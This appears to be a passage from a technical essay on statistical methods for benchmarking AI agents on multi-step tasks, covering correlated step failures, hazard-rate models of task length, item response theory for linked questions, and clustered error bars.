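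Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of a common cause. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns everything the agent tries works, and in the other 99% nothing does. A tester who starts a new campaign for each run will find a success rate of 1% at each of two milestones. If these successes were independent, the chance of passing both in two tries would be 1 in 10,000, but it is 1 in 100. This is an extreme version of the easy and hard tasks, and could arise if an agent sometimes had a password that worked everywhere.

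### Errors that the agent corrects

Multiplying first-try success rates also leaves out recovery within a run. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 60% chance of success, a 10% chance of failing beyond repair, and a 30% chance of an error that the agent notices, after which it can try again. The step's eventual chance of passing is 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%. Over four such steps, multiplying the first-try rates gives 13%, but the actual success rate is 54%.

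A Markov chain, a model with a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, can represent an agent's return to an earlier state. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) fit such chains to records of agents' runs, with end states that the agent cannot leave. They also test whether the records support the model. The test matters because an agent's next move may depend on how it reached a state, such as how many times it has already failed there.

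### Why good confidence estimates don't multiply

Some agents report how confident they are in each step, but multiplying these figures can give a wrong estimate of success on the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this can happen even when confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step, so that, for example, steps given 70% confidence succeed 70% of the time.

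The proof uses an agent with two steps whose results depend on one toss of a fair coin. The agent reports 50% confidence in each step. If both steps succeed only on heads, each succeeds half the time, so the confidences are perfectly calibrated. Their product is 25%, but the agent completes both steps 50% of the time. If step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the agent never completes both steps.

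For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact chance of completing both is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both rates are 0.6 and the correlation is 0.375. The formula gives 0.36 + 0.375 × 0.24, or 0.45, as before. For more than two steps, correlations between pairs are no longer enough, and the tester needs the success rate at each step among runs with no earlier error.

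The proof depends on judging each step by its own immediate goal. If a step instead counted as right only when the task could still succeed afterwards, the coin example in which the agent never completes both steps would no longer apply. Step one could never lead to success, so it would always count as wrong, and 50% confidence in it would be badly calibrated. But this definition makes steps hard to label, because neither the agent nor the tester can usually observe whether success is still possible.

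Lin and colleagues also measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates therefore underestimated success beyond the first few steps. In chains of separate questions, they found only weak evidence of a small positive correlation, in one of four conditions. The difference is plausible because an agent in a simulation acts on the results of its earlier actions.

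Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the product's error, but it is of little use for long tasks. In a typical 20-step example, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points once each step's correlation with error-free earlier work reaches about 0.13. Positive correlation makes the product too low, so it cannot explain why an agent's confidence, multiplied across steps, would be far above its actual success rate. Such an agent is probably overconfident about individual steps.

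### A constant failure rate for long tasks

The simplest way to predict success on long tasks is to assume that every step has the same chance of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to data from METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, its success rate declines exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

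Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The longest task it can do with 80% reliability should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long as the longest it can do with 50% reliability. For 99% reliability, the ratio is about 1/70.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the one METR used, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then, the 50% and 80% task lengths were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant failure rate predicts 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% lengths were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% lengths, compared with the predicted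 3 times or so. A difference in the same direction across several models is harder to attribute to noise.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his view after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k describes how the failure rate changes during the task. A k of 1 gives a constant rate, and a smaller k gives a rate that declines as the task goes on. Every model had a k significantly below 1, with most around 0.6, and the human k was about 0.37.

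The difference matters most for high reliability. Suppose an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks. A constant failure rate predicts 99% success on tasks of almost nine minutes, while a Weibull with a k of 0.6 predicts it on tasks of 31 seconds. Ord adds that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% task lengths about 20 times as long as the Weibull does. Estimates of this kind are therefore too uncertain to rely on for work that needs 99% reliability.

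### Does the failure rate really decline?

The failure rate among surviving runs can fall from step to step even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, every task has a constant failure rate of either 10% or 70% per step. The failure rate among surviving runs still falls from 40% at the first step to 25% at the second and eventually to 10%, only because most runs on the hard tasks fail early. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

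Zhao proves that the type of curve METR fits is compatible with a constant failure rate within each task whenever the curve's slope parameter is at or below 1, as it is for most of the recent models in METR's data. The curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task, provided tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not settle whether the failure rate is constant or rising.

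Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate is constant or rises during a task. If it is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises, the two-hour run is less likely to succeed, because its second hour has a higher failure rate than its first. Zhao's method therefore compares how often two runs of a task both succeed with how often single runs succeed on longer tasks.

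Zhao applied this method to METR's records and found no evidence that the failure rate declines, and some evidence that it rises. In the newer of two data releases, the results for nine of the ten leading models indicated a rising rate and excluded a constant one. But when Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timing people, none of the ten models' results did so. The evidence for a rising rate is therefore fragile, and it holds only if the start of a long task is no harder than a short task.

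Zhao tested this last assumption with the chains of calculations. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to those of a 24-step chain, so any difference in success on them had to come from the rest of the task. In the first experiment, 87% of runs got these steps right when they were the whole task, but 72% did when 24 more steps followed. Three further experiments also found lower success in the longer task. The difference was 31.5 percentage points in one of them, which used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps.

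Longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause for both models. A step can therefore be harder just because it is part of a longer task, and this produces the same end-of-task results as a failure rate that rises during the task. Both models were small and the task was artificial, so the effect may not be the same size for stronger agents doing real work, but the result still shows that testers can't take the assumption for granted.

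Mittal's experiments also produced mixed evidence. An exponential decline fit best of three simple curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the one task that required tools, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of 8-step trials and 13% of 16-step trials. A constant failure rate per step would have meant 76% success at 16 steps. Within long runs, average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising failure rate, but the averages appear to include runs that had already gone wrong, so earlier mistakes could explain the fall.

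A constant rate still gives a reasonable first guess of success at task lengths close to those a tester has measured. It is much less reliable for extrapolating from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, or from a 50% success rate to 99%. To learn how failure changes within a task, Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints and building long tasks that begin with the same steps as short ones. Testers can then run some tasks at both lengths to test directly whether the early steps have become harder.

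## Statistical models of ability for linked questions

Multiplying step rates forecasts results for one system on one kind of task. To compare systems that attempted different tasks, or to put tasks and systems on the same scale, testers use item response theory (IRT), which estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each question. Ordinary IRT counts every answer as separate evidence of ability, which is wrong for linked answers. *Equating Testlet Based tests NEAT DESIGN* (2014) lists three ways to handle linked questions: ignore the link, combine the questions into one question with several possible scores, or add a term to the model for the link.

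### Four models

The four best-known models for linked questions use the same S-shaped curve as ordinary IRT, but they differ in which probability the curve describes. Let F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), let θ be the test-taker's ability, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the difficulties of the steps in a three-step chain.

In the sequential model, it describes the chance of passing a step after passing the one before:

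P(pass step k, given a pass at step k − 1) = F(θ − bₖ)

The score is the number of steps passed before the first failure. A score of 0 has probability 1 − F(θ − b₁), a score of 1 has probability F(θ − b₁) × (1 − F(θ − b₂)), and so on. Gerhard Tutz published the model in 1990, and Dutch researchers developed it independently at about the same time. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (Tutz, 2020) illustrates it with the problem (√49 − 9)³, where a student has to find 7, then −2, then −8. A student can't do the subtraction without first finding the square root, even though the subtraction is easier.

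The sequential model assumes that a failure ends the chain and that the same ability matters at every step. It suits questions that presuppose an earlier answer ("on which line is the bug?") and steps that are impossible after an earlier failure, such as a failed login. *Beyond Partial Credit*, a note on models of this type, warns that they usually face too many extraneous factors to work well. In AI benchmarks, these could include a second valid route to the answer or a judge that wrongly marks an early step as failed.

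The partial credit model, from Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, compares neighbouring scores instead:

P(score of k, given a score of k − 1 or k) = F(θ − bₖ)

Together, these comparisons determine the probability of every score. For three steps, the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities in the proportions

1 : e^(θ − b₁) : e^(2θ − b₁ − b₂) : e^(3θ − b₁ − b₂ − b₃)

and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities themselves. The model needs ordered scores but doesn't require the test-taker to have earned the points in any particular order. It therefore suits a total over several linked questions when the tester doesn't know exactly how the answers affect one another.

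In the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, the curve gives the chance of reaching a score or exceeding it:

P(score of k or more) = F(a(θ − bₖ))

Here a is the question's discrimination. The probability of an exact score is the probability of scoring at least that much minus the probability of scoring at least one point more. If a test-taker has a 50% chance of scoring at least 1 and a 20% chance of scoring at least 2, the chance of scoring exactly 1 is 30%. The thresholds must increase, or some scores would have negative probabilities. This model suits a judge who rates a whole piece of work, for example by marking a repair as useless, partial or complete. Tutz points out that if a tester later merges two neighbouring scores, the graded response model still holds, while the other two models generally do not.

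The testlet model keeps the questions separate. A testlet is a group of questions with something in common, such as a reading passage. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999) added one term to the ordinary model:

P(question i right) = F(θ − bᵢ + γ)

The term γ is a bonus or penalty for one test-taker on one group of questions. A reader who already knows the subject of a passage has a positive γ on all its questions, and one who misread the first paragraph has a negative γ. The values average zero across test-takers, and the model estimates how widely they vary for each group of questions. If they don't vary, the model is ordinary IRT. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.testlet* (2026) implements the model in a software library and can group questions whose labels begin with the same task name.

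A testlet term describes a gate poorly because it makes the answers in a group correlated without accounting for their order. Suppose ability and both difficulties are zero, and the testlet term γ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Then either both questions have a 73% chance of success or both have a 27% chance. The chance of getting the first wrong and the second right should be zero with a strict gate, but in this model it is 19.7%, not much lower than the 25% for independent questions.

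### Three equally hard steps

The models can give very different results with the same numbers. Suppose a chain has three steps, and the test-taker's ability and all the difficulty values are zero. Since F(0) is one half, every comparison in every model comes out either way with probability one half.

| Score | Sequential | Partial credit | Graded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
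| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the sequential model, half of such test-takers fail the first step, half of the remainder fail the second, and half of those left fail the third, so an eighth finish.

When a question scored from 0 to 3 has three equal thresholds and a person's ability matches them, the partial credit model makes neighbouring scores equally likely, so all four scores have the same probability. The graded response model gives that person an even chance of scoring at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3, which means scores of 1 and 2 have zero probability. In practice, a tester using the graded response model would therefore never find three equal thresholds for a question on which people do score 1 or 2.

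Treating the difficulty values in the partial credit model as the difficulties of three successive steps gives the wrong pass rates. All three values are equal here, but 75% of the test-takers score at least 1, 67% of those score at least 2, and 50% of those score 3.

The reverse calculation is just as misleading. Suppose the chain is sequential and its steps are equally hard, so scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. A score of 0 is twice as likely as 1, so the first difficulty in the partial credit model is ln 2, or 0.69. The second is also 0.69, and the third is 0 because scores of 2 and 3 are equally likely. The last step seems easiest only because nobody who passes it can go on to a higher score.

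### The dispute over the word "step"

Masters derived the partial credit model by imagining someone working through a problem one step at a time. Ivo Molenaar objected in 1983 that the model doesn't justify reading its difficulty values as the difficulties of those steps. Verhelst and Verstralen (1991), in *The Partial Credit Model With Non-Sequential Solution Strategies*, also argued that the model does not imply such steps.

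The clearest counterexample is in Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*. Students calculate (1/2 + 0.25) / 0.03, where the addition is the first step and the division the second. One version adds a third step, taking the square root of the result. Another replaces the square root with an integral that almost no 15-year-old could solve. These are the invented probabilities for students of one particular ability:

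| Score | Square root | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.44999 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.00001 |

In both versions, half of the students who get the addition right also get the division right, so the division is equally hard in each, and the sequential model gives it the same difficulty. But the second difficulty in the partial credit model depends on the odds of scoring 2 rather than 1, which are 1 to 3 in the first version and about even in the second. That difficulty is therefore 1.10 lower when the third step is an integral, so making the last step harder seems to make the division easier.

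The argument resumed after Penfield (2014) explained all these models to students in terms of "step functions" in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*. Andrich (2015) replied in *The Problem With the Step Metaphor for Polytomous Models for Ordinal Assessments*, accepting the mathematics but arguing that the metaphor is incompatible with both the partial credit and the graded response models. In Andrich's example, which Tutz repeats, a judge decides what level an actor's performance reached, but nobody observes the actor climbing from one level to the next.

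The critics are right that the word "step" is a problem for linked questions. A table of partial credit "step difficulties" could badly mislead a benchmark designer who wants to know which step of a task is hardest. The word does no harm to someone who only wants the probability of each score, because Penfield's formulas give those probabilities correctly.

The order of those values can also mislead. Linacre (2001), in *Category, Step and Threshold*, explains that they fall out of order when some score is never the most likely one at any ability. Andrich argues that the model can help test whether the scores are in the intended order. But in the equally hard chain, the values of 0.69, 0.69 and 0 are out of order even though the scoring is fine, because few test-takers get far enough to stop at the later steps.

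The sequential and partial credit models can produce similar-looking curves, as in Penfield's plots of both with difficulties of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. How the questions work is therefore a better basis for choosing a model than a small difference in fit.

### Steps that the test-taker never reached

A tester can also keep the steps as separate questions and fit an ordinary IRT model. The tester must then decide what to record for steps after a failure, and recording a zero for each, the obvious choice, causes problems.

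In the equally hard chain, 1,000 test-takers with an ability of zero would produce these results:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the step | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Passed | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Pass rate, unreached steps wrong | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Difficulty | 0 | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| Pass rate, unreached steps missing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an ability of zero, the difficulty is the logarithm of the odds of failing, so a pass rate of 25% gives ln 3, or 1.10. Recording zeros for unreached steps makes three equally hard steps look progressively harder, because the later values include the difficulty of reaching the step. These values are the right thresholds for the graded response model at this ability, since they describe the chance of getting at least that far, but they are not the difficulties of the individual steps.

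The zeros also count one mistake three times, because IRT multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded answers. For someone who failed at step 1, the sequential model has only one factor, 1 − F(θ), which is 1.9 times as large at an ability of 0 as at an ability of 1. With three recorded failures and the false difficulties, the ratio rises to 3.2.

The false difficulties also give too much weight to success. In the sequential model, a completed chain is 3.1 times as likely at an ability of 1 as at an ability of 0. With the false difficulties, it is 6.2 times as likely, because two ordinary steps are treated as hard.

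Recording unreached steps as missing avoids both problems. The tester then fits the simplest IRT model, the one-parameter Rasch model, to the answers that exist. Verhelst and Verstralen describe the sequential model this way, as a Rasch model in which the test-taker sees the next question only after answering the current one correctly. The tester needs only a program that can fit the model with missing answers.

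The sequential model is closely related to the dropping rule, which removes questions from a system's average after a failed gate. Suppose systems P and Q each pass 20 steps before their first failures, and P fails 5 steps that it reaches while Q fails 10. If every step has a difficulty of zero, the model estimates their abilities as ln(20/5), or 1.39, and ln(20/10), or 0.69, which ranks P above Q, as pooled dropping does. Unlike a plain average, the model can also allow for some steps being harder than others, so a system that only reaches easy opening steps gains much less from its few attempts than it would under dropping.

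Leaving the cells for skipped steps blank is sound when the recorded answers alone determine which steps a system skips. If the test program stops after every recorded failure, the blanks add no information about ability beyond the failure itself. The failure must stay in the data, because blanking it too would leave each system with only successes.

Ignoring blank steps isn't sound when the agent decides what to skip. An agent might give up because the next step looks too hard, declare success too early, or run out of time because it works slowly. The blank is then a sign of low ability, and ignoring it rewards the agent for quitting. A sensible remedy is to record one failure at the step where the agent stopped and leave all later steps blank. For a time limit, this makes sense only if the test is meant to measure speed. A crash in the tester's own software should not count as a failure.

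The sequential model underestimates the difficulty of the last step if something other than general ability, such as a good plan, carries over from step to step. Most runs that reach the last step then have a good plan, so the step looks easier than it would if every run attempted it. The model doesn't correct for this because it has a single ability for each agent and no term for the plan.

### Merging a chain into one question

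A simpler remedy is to treat the whole chain as one question with several score levels. For the code-review chain, the tester replaces the four columns of zeros and ones with one column of scores from 0 to 4, then fits the partial credit or graded response model. Each chain enters the calculation once, so an early mistake no longer counts as several independent failures.

The tester doesn't need to know exactly how the answers depend on one another. Verhelst and Verstralen consider a model in which getting a particular combination of questions right has its own bonus or penalty, which is the same at every ability. They prove that the total score on a chain of linked questions then always follows the partial credit model, whatever the bonuses are. A chain of four questions could have 11 bonuses, but the partial credit model needs only four difficulty values for the chain, the same number as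 ordinary IRT. The scores on different chains must still be independent once ability is fixed, so the tester has to put all the questions that are linked to one another in the same chain.

The proof doesn't quite cover a strict gate. In the equally hard chain, a score of 1 is half as likely as a score of 0 when ability is 0, which implies a first partial credit difficulty of 0.69. When ability is 1, the same calculation gives 1.31. The partial credit model assumes that a difficulty is the same for everyone, so it can only approximate such a chain. The sequential model suits the merged score better, and it gives the same ability estimates as leaving the unreached steps blank.

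The gates also affect how much information merging loses. In a straight chain with strict gates, merging loses none, because a test-taker who scores 2 must have passed the first two steps and failed the third. Otherwise, four questions have 16 possible patterns of right and wrong answers but only five possible totals. Six patterns give a total of 2, including system Q's 1100 and system R's 0011.

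A tester also cannot tell from the totals which question was hard. Verhelst and Verstralen show that, if the questions were independent, the tester could in principle recover their difficulties from the totals but could not match each difficulty to its question. For four questions of different difficulty, 24 matchings would be possible.

Papers disagree about whether merging also makes ability estimates less precise. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* says that merging loses both statistical and diagnostic information. Verhelst and Verstralen prove that when the Rasch model holds for the separate questions, the standard errors are the same before and after merging. Both can be right. The Rasch model estimates ability using only the number of correct answers, which merging preserves. But if some questions discriminate better than others, a model that gives those questions more weight can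 get more information about ability from the separate answers than from their total.

Merging linked questions is therefore a good default for estimating overall ability when the links between them are complicated. The tester should still keep the separate answers, because they are the only way to find out later where systems fail.

### When one answer makes the next one harder

None of the four models quite fits an input link. A student who calculates the wrong speed for a falling ball can still attempt the energy, so the sequential model is too strict. The testlet model is too loose, because the speed affects the energy and not the other way round. The obvious solution is to let the first answer shift the difficulty of the second. Let r₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

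P(second answer right) = F(θ − b₂ − d × (1 − r₁))

The number d is how much harder the earlier mistake makes the later question. If d is zero, the questions are independent. As d grows, the link approaches a strict gate, where anyone who gets the earlier question wrong also gets the later one wrong.

In the earlier example, 80% of the students who got the speed wrong would have found the right energy from the correct speed, but only 10% found it from their own answer for the speed. If those students have equal ability, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:9, a factor of 36, so d is ln 36, or about 3.6. That is a very large shift, since a shift of 1 lowers a 73% chance of success to 50%.

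That calculation needs a supplied-answer run. With only an own-answer run, the tester must estimate d by comparing students who got the first answer right with those who got it wrong, after adjusting for ability.

The bonuses in Verhelst and Verstralen's model also connect answers, but they affect the earlier answer as well as the later one. Suppose ability and both difficulties are zero, and getting both answers right has a bonus of 0.5. The chance of getting the second answer right is then 62% after a right answer and 50% after a wrong one, as one would want. But the overall chance of getting the first answer right also rises, from 50% to 57%. This is reasonable when a student can look at both questions together, but not when the second question appears only after the first answer is final.

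Another extension, the item response tree, allows a different ability at each decision. Tutz describes its usual application to surveys, where one trait determines whether people agree with a statement and another whether they prefer extreme answers. A tree for code review could have one ability for noticing bugs and another for repairing them. This would suit a system that writes excellent repairs but overlooks half the bugs, which a single ability would describe badly. However, the tester has to estimate two abilities from the same data, and the estimate of repair ability would be very uncertain for a system that rarely notices bugs.

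### IRT for AI agents

Researchers already apply IRT to AI agents, but the 2026 examples model only one pass-or-fail outcome per attempt or task, not the individual steps.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave 11 agents 250 software projects with security flaws to find and repair. A repair passes only if it blocks the attack and the program's existing functions still work. The score is the product of these two results, so a patch that stops the attack but breaks the program gets zero, the same as one that fails both tests. The researchers then fitted the Rasch model to the number of passes in four attempts at each task.

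The Rasch model ranks the agents in the same order as their plain pass rates, as it should when every agent makes the same number of attempts at the same tasks. IRT therefore doesn't change the ranking, but it puts agents and tasks on a common scale. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. Even the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had a predicted chance below 50% on 66 of the tasks.

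Repeated attempts at one task also form a linked group. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of its attempts and had mixed results (both passes and failures) on 66 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2% but had mixed results on only 44. In the Rasch model, two agents of nearly equal ability should have about the same number of tasks with mixed results, and this difference is larger than chance would usually produce. GPT-6 Astra seems to have some tasks it can do reliably and others it can't do at all, beyond what the tasks' general difficulty explains. A testlet term for each agent on each task could represent this.

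Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into the language model's ability and the scaffold's. The chance of success is F(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty). This lets them combine results from several coding benchmarks, because the same agent seldom appears on two leaderboards but its model or scaffold often does. They can also predict how untested combinations of model and scaffold will perform. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents had several attempts at each task, their main analysis reduced the attempts to one result, a pass if at least half succeeded.

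*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using the steps. A language model summarises the record of each past attempt, including the files the agent explored and the edits it made. During training, these summaries adjust the task's difficulty and discrimination for that agent. A new agent then attempts only a tenth of the tasks, and the statistical model predicts its score on the whole benchmark with an average error of about 4 percentage points. The summaries carry useful information, but the outcome in the statistical model is still whether the agent solved the task, with no separate difficulty for finding the right file or writing the repair.

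*Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (Xu and Ji, 2026) models the individual moves people make in a game or puzzle. Each move has a value that depends on how much it helps to reach the goal. A player's ability, β, is how strongly the player prefers better moves, and the chance of choosing a move is proportional to e^(β × value). With two possible moves worth 1 and −1, a player with a β of 0 picks the better one half the time, and a player with a β of 1 picks it 88% of the time.

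Xu and Ji tested the model on simulated games of peg solitaire and on records from AQUALAB, an educational science game. In AQUALAB, players with higher estimated ability tended to complete more tasks and work more efficiently. The method could apply to AI agents in a similar game. It would be much harder to use on a large codebase, where the tester can't list the possible states or say how much an edit helps.

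A sequential model of AI agents needs only a pass or fail result at each checkpoint. Some benchmarks already publish such data in summary form. For CALVIN, researchers usually report the shares of runs that complete at least one, two, three, four and five tasks in a row. Dividing each share by the one before gives the pass rate at that position among the runs that reached it, which is what the sequential model describes. Estimating the difficulty of particular tasks would require the results of individual runs.

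### Few systems and many tasks

The biggest practical obstacle is the shortage of test-takers. School tests have thousands of pupils and perhaps fifty questions, while AI benchmarks have hundreds of tasks and a few dozen systems at most. Duan and colleagues used four coding benchmarks, which had at most 70 systems each. The largest had 2,294 tasks but only 14 systems.

Penfield reports that researchers have found stable estimates for the partial credit model with about 300 test-takers, and recommends models without a discrimination parameter when there are fewer than about 400. The AI benchmarks in these examples all test far fewer systems. Their estimates of task difficulty are imprecise because each task has results from only a few systems, but estimates of a system's ability can still be fairly precise because each system attempts many tasks.

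For example, if 8 of 11 systems of similar ability pass a step, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about 0.7. The 95% interval is then more than two and a half units wide, enough to range from very easy to moderately hard. With 300 test-takers and the same pass rate, the standard error would be 0.13. Estimates for the later steps of a chain are even less precise, because only the systems that reach those steps provide data. A step that every system passes, or every system fails, has no finite difficulty estimate without further assumptions.

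Repeated attempts help a little. Four attempts by each of 11 agents give 44 results per task, but these are less informative than results from 44 different systems because they show how reliably those 11 agents do the task and add nothing about how hard it would be for other systems. Many systems on a leaderboard are also versions of the same few models, so even the number of systems can overstate the amount of independent evidence.

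The most effective remedy is to estimate fewer numbers. In a benchmark of 250 chains with four steps each, the partial credit model has 1,000 difficulties. If the steps are comparable across chains, as when every task consists of detecting a bug, locating it, explaining it and repairing it, the tester can give each chain one overall difficulty and each kind of step one adjustment shared by all chains. That takes 254 numbers. In the partial credit family this is the rating scale model, which Penfield says can work with 200 test-takers or fewer, and Tutz describes a sequential version. This approach assumes that repair is harder than location by the same amount in every program. That won't be exactly true, but an adjustment averaged over all 250 chains is much more useful than a separate guess for each one.

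A tester can also predict difficulty from the task itself. Ge and colleagues first fit ordinary IRT, then train a second model to predict each task's difficulty from its description, reference solution, tests and surrounding code. They do this for whole tasks, but the same idea could work for steps, for instance by using the size of the codebase to predict how hard a bug is to locate. The second model would need enough chains to learn from, and any errors in the difficulties it was trained on would carry over into its predictions.

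With a dozen systems, it is often better not to estimate step difficulties. If every system attempts every chain, readers can answer most of their likely questions from the average number of steps completed and the pass rate at each step. IRT is worth using when systems have attempted different sets of tasks, or when the tester wants to predict results on tasks that a system hasn't tried. The tester should then show how uncertain the estimates are. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues refitted their model to 300 resampled versions of the data, and their estimates of the number of tasks too hard for the strongest agent ranged from 48 to 78.

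## What goes wrong when linked answers are counted as independent

A benchmark with 100 chains of four questions produces 400 answers, and standard formulas treat them as independent. If the answers within a chain tend to be right or wrong together, they contain less information than 400 independent answers would. Ignoring this makes error bars too narrow, and it can also distort estimates of the test's reliability, the quality of its questions and the test-takers' ability.

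### Error bars that are too narrow

Suppose a system gets half of the 400 answers right. If they were independent, the standard error of its score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. Survey statisticians correct this figure with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each chain, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same chain, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With a ρ of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6, or 2.8. The 400 answers then carry as much information as about 143 independent ones (400 / 2.8). The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.67, to 4.2 points, which widens the 95% interval from roughly 45–55% to 42–58%.

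*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for calculating the clustered standard error directly from the answers. The tester subtracts the overall average from each answer's score (1 or 0) and adds up the differences within each chain. The tester then squares the chain totals, sums the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of answers. The result is approximately the clustered standard error. For gated scoring, the tester can use the gated credits in place of the raw scores.

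In the invented example with ten chains of four questions, systems P and Q both get 20 of 40 answers right, so the naive standard error is 7.9 points for each. P gets five chains entirely right and five entirely wrong, which makes its clustered standard error 15.8 points. Q gets exactly half of every chain right, so deviations from its mean score cancel within each chain and its clustered standard error is zero. Dependence can therefore narrow an error bar as well as widen it, although a standard error of zero from only ten chains isn't credible.

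Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with grouped questions. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM repeats the same math problems in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
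| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H loses far less information, partly because it has about three questions per passage while DROP has 16. If each benchmark's groups were equal in size, the ratios would imply a within-group correlation of roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. None of these benchmarks has gates, so the table doesn't show how large the correction would be for chains.

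The correction also affects comparisons between systems. Miller recommends taking the difference between two systems' scores on each question and then clustering those differences. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 chains, each system's score has a clustered standard error of 4.2 points, and their chain scores have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then also 4.2 points, so a six-point lead could easily be chance. A tester who assumed 400 independent answers, with the same correlation between systems, would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points and call the lead significant.

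Sometimes the right group is larger than a chain. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues for the principle that grouping should depend on how the researchers drew the sample, not only on whether answers are correlated. For example, Cuadron and Gupta's 280 chains of coding requests came from 140 projects, so a cautious analysis would group them by project. The same problem affects strict success, which leaves one score per chain, because chains from the same project may still succeed or fail together.

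Repeating the test on the same questions can remove only part of the variance in the score. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts would cut it by two-thirds. Only new questions can reduce the rest, which for linked questions means adding new chains.

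### Benchmarks with few chains

Even the clustered formula understates uncertainty when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50 groups. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated results from systems with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. With small sets of grouped questions, both the naive interval, which treats answers as independent, and the clustered interval, which accounts for the grouping, were too narrow.

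Only a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, varying around the system's overall rate, worked at every size. The model should suit many chains better than the standard formula, but it can't represent a system like Q. Separate success rates can only make answers within a group agree more often than chance, and answers within Q's chains agree less often than chance because every chain has the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

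*evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, handles the routine cases. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups instead of individual answers. Groups are the right unit for chains of linked answers, but Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests.

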